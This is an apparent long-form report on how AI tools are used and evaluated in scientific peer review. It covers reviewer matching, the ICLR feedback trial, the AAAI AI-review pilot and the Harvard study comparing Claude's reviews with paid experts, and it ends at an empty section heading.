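Before a program can assess a researcher's publications, it has to identify which ones are theirs. If it merges two people with the same name, it credits each with the other's expertise. If it splits one person into two, it misses part of their work and possibly a conflict of interest recorded under the other profile. Liu and colleagues matched authors by email address first and then by affiliation, and used a language model for uncertain cases. They kept profiles separate without good evidence for merging them, which is sensible for measuring expertise but riskier for detecting conflicts. Publishers also run separate conflict checks. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence in peer review*, Frontiers has software that warns when a manuscript's authors have previously worked with its editor or reviewers.

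Software finds well-known researchers easily, so they are often at risk of overuse. A researcher with 200 papers is much more likely than one with ten to have a paper that closely resembles a manuscript. Limiting the number of papers in each profile would reduce this advantage with little loss of accuracy, because Stelmakh and colleagues found that TF-IDF stopped improving once a profile contained about eight recent papers. Conferences also limit how many papers each person reviews, but a journal's software may not have data on how many invitations a researcher has received from other publishers.

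Liu and colleagues warn that automated assignment may favour prolific researchers and prominent institutions over people early in their careers, but they give no measurements. The risk is plausible because a program has little information about people who have published little. Yang and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with fewer than three publications from their training data. A program could also miss researchers who publish mainly in regional journals if its database doesn't cover those journals. The tests can't rule out bias by gender or region either, since 78% of Stelmakh and colleagues' participants were men and 74% worked in the United States.

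Charlin and Zemel hoped that automation would bring new people into reviewing and break up cliques. It could do so where editors now rely on people they know. A journal can check whether this happens by comparing both the reviewers its software suggests and those its editors invite with recent authors in the field, by country, gender and career stage.

High affinity does not protect against fake reviewers. Some journals let authors suggest reviewers, and a dishonest author can name a real expert but supply an email address they control. The software does not flag the suggestion because the expert's publications fit the manuscript, and the author then reviews their own paper. An editor can prevent this by ignoring the supplied address and writing to one from the expert's university page or a recent publication.

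## Helping human reviewers write better reports

Even a well-matched reviewer may send a report that calls the work "not novel" without naming any similar work. The author then doesn't know what to fix, and the editor can't tell whether the objection is sound. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that authors at a large computational linguistics conference in 2023 flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly for vague criticism. Some conferences have responded by adding full AI reviews. Others have tried tools that help reviewers with the reading or writing but leave the judgement to them.

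### When a tool can help

Software can summarise the manuscript, explain an unfamiliar benchmark or supply a checklist before reviewers start reading. While reading, reviewers can ask a language model questions, such as where the authors explain why patients dropped out. Software can then comment on their draft reports and, once all the reports have arrived, summarise them for the editor.

Most early studies of these aids used prototypes or imagined situations instead of live reviewing. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes several. ReviewFlow, a prototype for inexperienced reviewers, recommended citations and turned notes into an outline. Its users wrote reviews that were better organised and covered more, but they still struggled to turn its prompts into substantive criticism. In another study, reviewers using ChatGPT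 found it easier to put their judgements into words but saved no time overall because they had to check what it wrote.

One concern about MetaWriter, a prototype that helps a senior reviewer combine several reports, is that individual reviewers' views would get lost. This matters to editors because disagreement is often the most useful part of a set of reports. An editor who reads in a summary that "reviewers had mixed views on the analysis" may not notice that the only statistician among them considers it invalid.

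### How the ICLR tool wrote its comments

The best evidence on any of these aids comes from ICLR's 2025 conference, where Thakkar and colleagues tested AI comments on drafted reviews. Before reviewing began, they randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would receive comments. In total, 22,467 reviews were assigned to receive comments and 22,364 served as controls.

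The tool checked reviewers' reports for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Its developers did not want it to add criticisms of its own. It had the text of the paper and the report but not the reviewer's scores. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a report, the tool posted comments that only that reviewer and the conference's chairs could read. The reviewer could revise the report or ignore the comments.

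Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced each set of comments in five steps. Two copies of the model separately drafted comments, and a third merged them. A fourth removed comments that were wrong, unclear or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Language models then tested whether the comments were constructive, addressed the reviewer, went beyond repeating the review and followed the format. If the comments failed, the tool started again, and if they failed a second time, it sent the reviewer nothing. The process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review, or roughly $11,000 for the whole feedback group.

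None of the four final tests checked whether a comment was true, so accuracy depended on the earlier steps. To limit errors, the developers instructed the model to point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the passage that answered the reviewer. It therefore rarely did so, and most of its comments were requests for more detail. In one successful case, a reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

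The tool posted comments on 18,946 reviews. It classified another 2,692 as needing none, and 829 received none because the tool's comments on them failed the tests. Thakkar and colleagues write that less than 8% of the selected reviews went without comments, but the correct figure is 16%. They seem to have divided by all the reviews at the conference. The developers had told the model that most review comments are already clear enough, yet it suggested improvements to nearly nine out of ten reviews. The NeurIPS checklist assistant also tended to find fault with almost everything.

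### What reviewers changed

| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their report | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received comments |
| Average change in the report's length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to those replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
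| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

In the control group, which received no message, 9.4% of reviewers revised their reports, so the comments prompted roughly one reviewer in six to revise. A plain reminder to reread the report might have produced some of the same revisions, but the trial can't show how many.

Reviewers who revised after receiving comments added 80 words on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 estimated that they had used about two-thirds of their comments, though a model may overestimate how often people follow its own advice. Most reviewers changed nothing, so reviewers as a whole used fewer than one in five comments.

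To find out whether the revisions were improvements, two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar describe this as an improvement in "89% of the cases" in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a summary on the conference's blog. But the 100 reviews all came from reviewers who had received three or four comments and used more than 60% of them. The result therefore applies to reviewers who took most of the advice, a minority even of those who received it.

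The effects on the discussion between authors and reviewers were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer, which Thakkar and colleagues interpret as greater engagement. Authors may well have written more because the criticisms were clearer, but they could also have had more requests to deal with.

The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. If the three groups of papers were equal in size, as planned, the data are compatible with anything from a very slight fall in acceptance to a rise of about three percentage points. That rise would mean about 350 more acceptances at a conference of that size, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect that authors would care about.

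### How reviewers felt about the comments

Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 people who had received the ICLR comments and interviewed nine of them. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and flyers at the conference, and paid £5 per completed survey. More than half said they were at bachelor's or master's level. Among respondents, 57% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial, so they were probably more enthusiastic than the average reviewer.

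Even this group rated the comments close to neutral. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, they gave them 4.5 for relevance, 4.2 for usefulness and 3.9 for being constructive. Only three of the ten average ratings differed significantly from neutral, and none would after a standard correction for testing ten statements at once.

The interviewees mostly accepted help with wording. One had added two or three sentences to a 200-word report, and another appreciated the reminder to criticise politely. They resented comments that could have applied to any review, such as advice to ask for more references. Some also disliked having a machine assess their work. "It's like a critic", one complained, adding that a senior reviewer would like it even less. The survey partly supports this prediction, since more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

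The comments were less welcome because they arrived when the reviewers thought they had finished. Some reviewers also felt that extra detail could wait until the authors asked for it. Chen and colleagues did not measure how long reviewers spent revising their reports.

Reviewers acknowledged improvements in their reports but did not find the tool very helpful, which the researchers call a paradox. A simple explanation is that authors get most of the benefit of a clearer report while reviewers do the extra work. The reviewers wanted help with their hardest tasks, such as finding earlier work with the same idea or understanding results from another field. Some also wanted software to help the senior reviewers who oversee each paper by checking reviewers' factual claims.

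Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the comments reduced reviewers' sense of ownership of their reports. The average response to a statement that the tool made them feel less ownership was 3.9, almost exactly neutral, but the answers varied so widely that at least nine of the 51 reviewers must have agreed with it. Reviewers tended to disagree that the tool made them less accountable, though this tendency was not statistically significant.

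### Why the quality of a review is hard to measure

Whether a tool improves reports depends on what counts as a good report, and people's ratings are a poor guide. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) tested such ratings at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. They lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information. They repeated the summary in other sections, pasted in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions.

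Each of 458 experienced reviewers then rated one version of one review on a seven-point scale. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. The raters also scored the padded reviews higher for covering everything a review should, even though the padding added nothing new.

This weakens the evidence from ICLR, where the judges compared original reports with longer, revised versions. But the ICLR reviewers who revised their reports added only about 80 words on average, far less than the padding at NeurIPS. Length may have contributed, but it probably doesn't fully explain why the judges preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

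Authors' ratings are also biased towards favourable reviews. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs in which the same author had rated a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. The two reviews were similar in length and had received similar ratings from other people. On average, authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher. A tool that only made reviewers more lenient could therefore raise authors' satisfaction without improving the reports.

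Two people rating the same pair of reviews also disagreed about which was better around 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. Collecting more ratings averages out this kind of disagreement, but it doesn't correct a preference for long reviews that most raters share.

Language models give more consistent ratings, but they may not be a solution, because the standard they share evidently differs somewhat from that of experts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared how models and expert scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. On whether a reviewer's point was significant, the models agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, but with the experts at only 0.43 to 0.55.

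A better test would count the flaws that reviewers find. Goldberg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which reviewers assessed a made-up manuscript with known flaws, and editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of them. A journal could randomly assign reviewers to assess such a manuscript with or without the new tool, then count the flaws each group reported. This would not measure how well reviewers judge a paper's importance, but reviewers could not easily raise the count by padding their reports. The ICLR trial had no such measure, so it shows that comments can make criticisms more specific, but not that they help reviewers find more flaws.

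### The Springer Nature and Google DeepMind assistant

On 26 October 2026, Springer Nature and Google DeepMind announced that they were developing a review assistant together. Their press release, *Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience* (2026), describes a tool for reviewers to use while reading a manuscript. It should help them navigate the manuscript, analyse its text, charts and figures, and identify parts that may need closer attention. This is much closer to what the ICLR reviewers asked for than comments on a finished draft.

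The assistant uses DeepMind's Gemini models but runs only on Springer Nature's private version of Google's Gemini Enterprise platform. According to the companies, the content they use to develop and test it stays within that environment. This addresses the main risk of pasting an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot. The companies do not say in their announcement how long they will keep the material or whether authors can opt out.

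The companies were still testing a prototype and gave no results, so they have yet to show that reviewers who use the assistant find more errors, save time or write better reports. It's also unclear how carefully reviewers would read the parts of a manuscript that the assistant does not mark. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed most of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers. A newer model in a purpose-built tool should do better, but reviewers who checked only the marked passages would still miss any errors elsewhere.

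### Whose opinion ends up in the report

Reviewers who start from an AI summary may accept its account of what matters without noticing, whereas those who have already formed a view can compare the tool's suggestions with it. Editors therefore face a trade-off, because help at the start of a review can save the most work but can also influence the reviewer's judgement the most.

An AI tool can supply part of the opinion in a report even if it comments only after the reviewer has written a draft. In an example from Thakkar and colleagues, a reviewer complained that a paper had not considered visual tasks beyond classification. The tool suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the report word for word. The objection was the reviewer's own, but the authors had to answer questions generated by a model.

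The evidence on how often AI tools change reviewers' judgements is mixed. In ICML's 2026 trial, banning language models made almost no difference to decisions, though many reviewers broke the ban. In a survey after AAAI's 2026 pilot, described by Biswas and colleagues, most reviewers said the AI review had not changed their evaluation, while a minority said it had. People don't always know what has influenced them, so the true share could be higher.

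Studies that infer AI use from the wording of reviews have more worrying findings. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises an analysis of ICLR's 2024 reviews, at least 15.8% of which appeared to be AI-assisted. These reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same papers. Papers that received an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers, and 4.9 points higher in borderline cases. The same article reports that senior reviewers whose summaries showed signs of AI use were more likely to recommend acceptance for papers with the same reviewer scores. These differences don't prove that the tools caused the leniency, because lenient or hurried people may be more likely to use AI.

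AI use may also affect which qualities reviewers discuss. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR mentioned originality noticeably less often than other reviews. An editor who relies on reviewers to judge whether a result is new should therefore ask them directly.

A shared tool can also make several reviewers wrong in the same way. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human biases are spread across reviewers with different expertise, while an AI system's biases are centralised. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain flaw half the time. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all check only the passages that the same assistant marks, and it misses the flaw half the time, all three will miss it half the time.

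Randomised trials could measure this influence. For 2026, NeurIPS designed a trial in which reviewers worked on each paper without help, with a language model they could question freely, or with a model and more structured guidance. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers stick to their first scores by showing one group a flawed version of a paper and correcting it after the initial review. A journal could adapt this method by showing reviewers a flawed AI summary and correcting it later, to test whether they stick to a tool's assessment.

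Until such results are available, it is safest for reviewers to record their scores and main criticisms before any tool offers an evaluation. They can still use software earlier to find a passage or explain a term, provided it links each answer to the relevant place in the manuscript. Similarly, ICML's permissive policy let reviewers ask a model to help them understand a paper but not to list its strengths and weaknesses, according to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a blog post by one of the conference's senior reviewers. Marking passages for closer attention falls somewhere between explaining a paper and evaluating it, so a journal should decide in advance whether reviewers may see an assistant's marks before reading the paper.

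Journals that allow such help should provide the tool themselves. *LLM tool use in manuscript review* recommends that publishers and funders identify suitable tools and ideally pay for them, so that cost doesn't push reviewers towards free services with weaker protection. If an editor also wants a model's opinion of the paper, requesting a separate, labelled AI review is better than letting that opinion enter through the human reports. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried, which makes an independent AI review more valuable than one blended into a human report.

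## Reviews written by AI compared with human reviews

In 2023, researchers mostly judged AI reviews by how closely they matched human ones. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4's comments on a paper overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other. *NEJM AI* published the result in 2024, and *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, still cites it.

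Matching the overlap between human reviews is a low bar, because two reviewers of the same paper often raise different points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that a human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another human had raised about the same paper, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. Overlap can also be a misleading measure of a review's usefulness. A model that asked every author for a larger sample would match many human reviews without helping anyone, and it would get no credit for finding a fatal error that everyone else had missed.

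Agreement with human decisions to accept or reject papers is also a weak test of AI reviews. NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. More recent studies have therefore looked at whether the criticisms in AI reviews are true and useful.

### How AAAI produced 22,977 AI reviews

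Biswas and colleagues, who ran the pilot at AAAI's 2026 conference, found that simply giving a language model a paper and asking for a review doesn't produce good reviews, so they divided the work into steps. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each paper both as a PDF and as plain text with the equations and tables written out in code, because it had misread these in the PDF in early tests. The model then examined the paper in five stages, each with separate instructions and access to its earlier findings.

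| Stage | What the model examined | Extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim | None |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | None |
| Evaluations | Comparisons with other methods, data, measures and statistics | Running code |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Running code |
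| Significance | Novelty compared with related work | Web search |

Next, GPT-5 combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. The final version listed strengths, weaknesses and references but gave no score or recommendation. Its instructions excluded preprints from the search for related work, so the model could have missed the newest competing results in a fast-moving field.

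Biswas and colleagues inspected the output of the five stages for the first 30% of papers before processing the rest. A smaller model then searched all the reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing parts and anything that revealed an author's identity, and people read every review it flagged. The smaller model was not given the papers, so it couldn't detect false criticisms. A separate check of the 1,356 references in 100 reviews found one with the wrong venue and none that were invented.

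The system wrote all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, and OpenAI, a sponsor, covered the cost by donating credits. Each AI review was clearly labeled and appeared alongside at least two human reviews in the first phase. Senior committee members could use the AI reviews when deciding which papers to advance, but the AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers. Only authors whose papers advanced could reply, so a mistake in an AI review could have counted against a rejected paper before its authors had a chance to correct it.

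### What authors and reviewers thought of the AI reviews

AAAI invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). Human reviews did better on the other three, as respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors (0.22) and include wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

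Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

These ratings are encouraging but probably overstate the quality of the AI reviews. Everyone knew which review came from a model, and the AI reviews gave no scores. Goldberg and colleagues found at NeurIPS that authors tend to rate a review more highly when it favours their paper, so authors may have rated the AI reviews more highly because they could not recommend rejection. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and authors submitted only 575 responses about the 22,977 AI reviews.

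The overall averages are also hard to compare because the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors gave every review 0 and committee members gave every review 0.5, the AI reviews would average 0.18 points higher even though neither group preferred them. This couldn't explain a lead of 0.67, but it could matter for the smaller differences. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group and found larger differences among authors than among committee members.

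Some of the reviews labeled human may also have been written by AI. At ICLR 2026, a detector classified about 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* If something similar happened at AAAI, the survey partly compared reviews from a carefully built AI system with reviews that people had hastily generated with a chatbot.

In 320 written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Other complaints were about nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow grasp of the paper's field. One author wrote that the AI review had raised almost all the necessary concerns but sometimes read like an exhaustive checklist, with little sense of which problems mattered most.

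### Which planted errors the AAAI system found

To test the system without relying on opinions, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five stages. A language model made 783 faulty versions of 120 papers from the previous year's conference by inserting one error at a time. The full system then reviewed each version, and so did GPT-5 with a single prompt. Another model judged whether each review had identified the planted error. Two people inspected a sample of 35 errors to see whether a reviewer ought to mention them.

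| Type of error | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Valid errors in the human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

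Dividing the work into stages clearly helped, although the full system also used at least eight requests per paper instead of one. The gain was largest for errors in a paper's story, such as a main claim that the evidence does not support. The benchmark doesn't measure how many false criticisms came with the correct ones. Nobody gave the altered papers to human reviewers, so 63.9% could be better or worse than a typical reviewer's result.

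The system did worst on significance errors, but this may be partly due to the test, since the two inspectors agreed that only three of the seven significance errors in their sample deserved a mention. The system also dropped some errors it had already found. Its significance stage alone detected 53% of the significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review. An editor using such a system might want to see the notes from each stage as well as the finished report.

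### Claude against well-paid experts

AAAI's reviewers were unpaid, and many were inexperienced. King and Worthington instead chose human reviewers who worked under unusually good conditions, at rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. The reviewers also know that good work may bring another paid review. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

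The study covered all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026 and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it received only the paper and rapidPeer's instructions for reviewers. In the other, it received instructions written for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote those instructions before judging began and did not adjust them in response to the scores.

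GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company so that no model would grade reviews from its own model family. GPT-5.5 judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. The judge chose the better review overall and also compared the reviews in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, skipping any that did not apply to the paper.

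The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs and the human review won none (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026). In the other two pairs, the judge's choice changed when the order of the reviews changed. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were which, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). According to King and Worthington, the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in every comparison, both overall and in each area.

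The researchers also tested whether the judge was responding only to style. Stephen Turner, a researcher who writes about AI in peer review, notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) that GPT-5.5 still chose the AI reviews after the human reviews were rewritten in an AI's style, and when the two reviews were of similar length. The length check is especially useful because padding alone raised the ratings of reviews in the NeurIPS experiment. The judge made its overall choice from the two reviews alone, but giving it the full manuscript made little difference. It still chose the AI review in at least 132 pairs, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

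King and Worthington checked the reviews for accuracy by comparing their claims with the manuscripts. They counted a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. The AI reviews in this check were the ones Claude wrote without special instructions or web access, and the human reviews were written by experts who were paid to read the papers closely. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%).

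### Objections to the Harvard study

The sociologist Hendrik Erz thinks a win rate of almost 100% should make readers suspicious. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (2026), he collects several criticisms of the study, although he believes that language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts. But if a judge values thoroughness and one side is always somewhat more thorough, that side will win every time. The 132 wins therefore show that the difference was consistent, but not how large it was.

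One criticism is that a language model produced the criteria by which another model judged the reviews. Dolan describes the seven areas as rapidPeer's own and says the AI decided only which ones applied to each paper. The objection doesn't affect the judge's overall choice, which was made separately.

The editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. They had not read the manuscripts, and Erz reports signs that they were not specialists in the papers' subjects. They could therefore tell which review looked more helpful but often not which was right. All 30 judgements also seem to concern the same ten pairs of reviews. Even if the judgements were independent, the result would be consistent with a true preference rate for AI between 69% and 96%.

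The accuracy check fills some of this gap, but it covers only statements that the manuscript can refute. If a reviewer says that nobody in the field trusts a certain survey question, the manuscript probably won't address the claim, so the check would not count it as an error even if it were false. The check also can't show whether a true criticism is important.

Erz, a critic of the study, says that nearly all the papers were quantitative, while its authors, King and Worthington, say that they included formal models and purely qualitative studies. Both could be right if there were only a few such papers. King and Worthington want more evidence before anyone applies the results outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. They also disclosed that they helped create and run rapidPeer, but this would give them little reason to want its human reviewers to do worse than AI.

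The study supports the fairly strong conclusion that a leading model with good instructions can give authors a more thorough report on a social science draft than a paid expert can, and misread the draft less often. But rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to dwell on whether a paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington did not test whether AI reviews lead to better acceptance decisions, whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviewing.

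### Judging one criticism at a time

In the study of *Nature* journals, 45 scientists rated criticisms of papers from their own specialties, which avoided the problem of judges who don't know the subject. They spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, then rated the significance of the correct ones. If a correct criticism had at least some significance, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

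GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of the three ratings, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the best human. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. King and Worthington, by contrast, found that AI made fewer errors. The *Nature* study used older models and tougher judges, who could recognise mistakes about the field as well as misreadings of the paper.

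The scores also favour short reviews. The organisers limited each model to five criticisms per paper, and the models made 4.2 on average, compared with 8.8 in human reviews. If the scores are roughly the share of criticisms that were good, GPT-5.2 made about two or three good criticisms per paper. A human with the average number of criticisms and a score of 48.2% would have made about four. An editor with little time might still prefer the shorter list, but the paper's authors could learn more from the longer one.

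Reviews of one paper in the study, about simulating molecules, show how AI and human reviewers can differ. An AI reviewer inspected the paper's code and found that a central calculation could fail when the examples it used became too similar. It quoted the paper, the code and the software's documentation, and reproduced the failure in a small test. This work required patience and access to the code. A human reviewer drew on knowledge of what other chemists do and want, suggesting a comparison with a method commonly used for such problems and asking whether the new technique could speed up another type of calculation.

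About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, so adding one AI review to a set of human ones can bring in new points. Each additional AI review would add less, because the overlap between two AI reviewers was, by one measure, 21%, compared with 3% between two humans. Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from misunderstanding a specialty's usual methods, losing track of material in long papers and their supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. The organisers concluded that current AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

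All 82 papers eventually appeared in a *Nature* journal, so the study can't show how well AI reviewers handle papers that deserve rejection. The human reviews were also public, and some of them may have been in the models' training data. RapidPeer's reviews were private, which makes the Harvard study stronger on this point.

### Why other comparisons disagree

Two medical studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 119 articles from the journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviews with 77 human reviews, using 40 manuscripts from a cardiology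 journal, half accepted and half rejected. Two editors who did not know the source of each review rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

| Study | AI reviewer | Human reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 in several stages, with code and web search | Conference volunteers | Participants, who knew which was which, preferred AI on six of nine criteria |
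| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8, with and without web search | Well-paid experts | GPT-5.5 preferred AI in 132 of 134 pairs, and former editors in 26 of 30 judgements |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, with access to files and code | Reviewers for *Nature* journals | Specialists rated GPT-5.2 above the best human and the other two about level |
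| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Reviewers for *BMJ Open* | Humans raised more detailed and varied points |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Reviewers for a cardiology journal | Editors preferred AI on five of seven criteria |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which model researchers use and how they use it. The name "ChatGPT" has covered many different models, and the gap between an old one and a new one can be larger than the gap between AI and human reviewers. Even with the same model, AAAI's system found about 50% more errors than a single prompt did. Researchers who paste a manuscript into a chatbot are testing something quite different from a system that can run the authors' code.

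The choice of judge and criteria probably explains more of the pattern than the quality of the human reviews does. Quality cannot be the whole explanation, because the Harvard study had perhaps the best human reviewers and they lost by the widest margin. Editors who compare whole reports may reward clear organisation and completeness, at which language models excel. Specialists who check each criticism will notice when a model has misunderstood their field. Criteria such as variety also favour humans whenever a study compares two or three human reports with a single AI report.

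The *BMJ Open* result is still good evidence that a journal shouldn't expect useful reviews from just any chatbot. But the AAAI, Harvard and *Nature* studies are more relevant to an editor considering a carefully designed system built on a current model.

### Whether editors would make better decisions

A list of 15 things to fix helps an author, but it doesn't necessarily help an editor decide whether the paper is sound and important enough to publish. A thorough list of small problems may make that harder to judge.

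In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, to simulate a review committee. The model reviewed each paper in several roles, including a theorist, an experimentalist and a habitual critic. It then weighed the reviews and recommended acceptance or rejection. On 1,963 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference, this recommendation matched the real decision 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

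The 81.8% is well above the 54.5% that a program could get by rejecting every paper in this sample. However, the sample was probably easier than real reviewing, because Sahu and colleagues included every paper that ICLR had chosen for a talk or other special attention. These made up 66% of the accepted papers in the sample but only 16% of those at the conference. Ordinary accepted papers, which are presumably harder to tell from rejected ones, therefore made up a smaller share. But the comparison with human reviewers was unfair to the AI, because the reviewers had influenced the decisions that they then "predicted".

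The recommendations of the committee's individual members depended heavily on their instructions. When Sahu and colleagues told the model to be critical, it matched 53.6% of decisions, and when they told it to be permissive, it matched 46.8%. It would get about the same rates by rejecting or accepting every paper, respectively. The committee's theorist matched 71.9%. If an editor asks one model for one verdict, the answer may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the paper.

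Without such tuning, models can give verdicts that are useless to a selective journal. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals, human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* found milder leniency. The model identified many of the problems human experts had stressed but gave more generous ratings.

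Several studies also suggest that AI is weakest at judging importance. This was the main complaint in AAAI's written comments, and Sahu and colleagues found that their system struggled to assess new methods and theoretical contributions. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* concludes that a model can judge the correctness and clarity of a finance paper but not its importance. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) reports a similar view from the computer scientist James Zou, who took part in the ICLR feedback trial. In the Harvard study, AI reviews did better than human reviews even on theory and ideas. This does not necessarily contradict the other findings, because giving an author good comments on an idea is easier than deciding which of many papers has the best one.

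The human decision is a poor standard for any of these tests, although Zancanaro and colleagues call agreement with the editor's final decision the outcome that ultimately matters. An editor normally decides after reading the human reviews, which gives those reviews an advantage. The NeurIPS experiments also showed how much a decision depends on which committee makes it. The two committees agreed more often than chance would predict, since NeurIPS rejects most papers, but a perfect reviewer would still disagree with either of them quite often.

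A better standard would be what happens to a paper later, such as whether other researchers can repeat the results or find a serious error. A journal could randomly choose half its submissions to receive an AI review, let editors decide as usual, and compare the two groups of published papers a few years later. It would also need to follow the papers it rejected, because rejecting good work is as much a failure as publishing bad work.

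### Whether the papers get better

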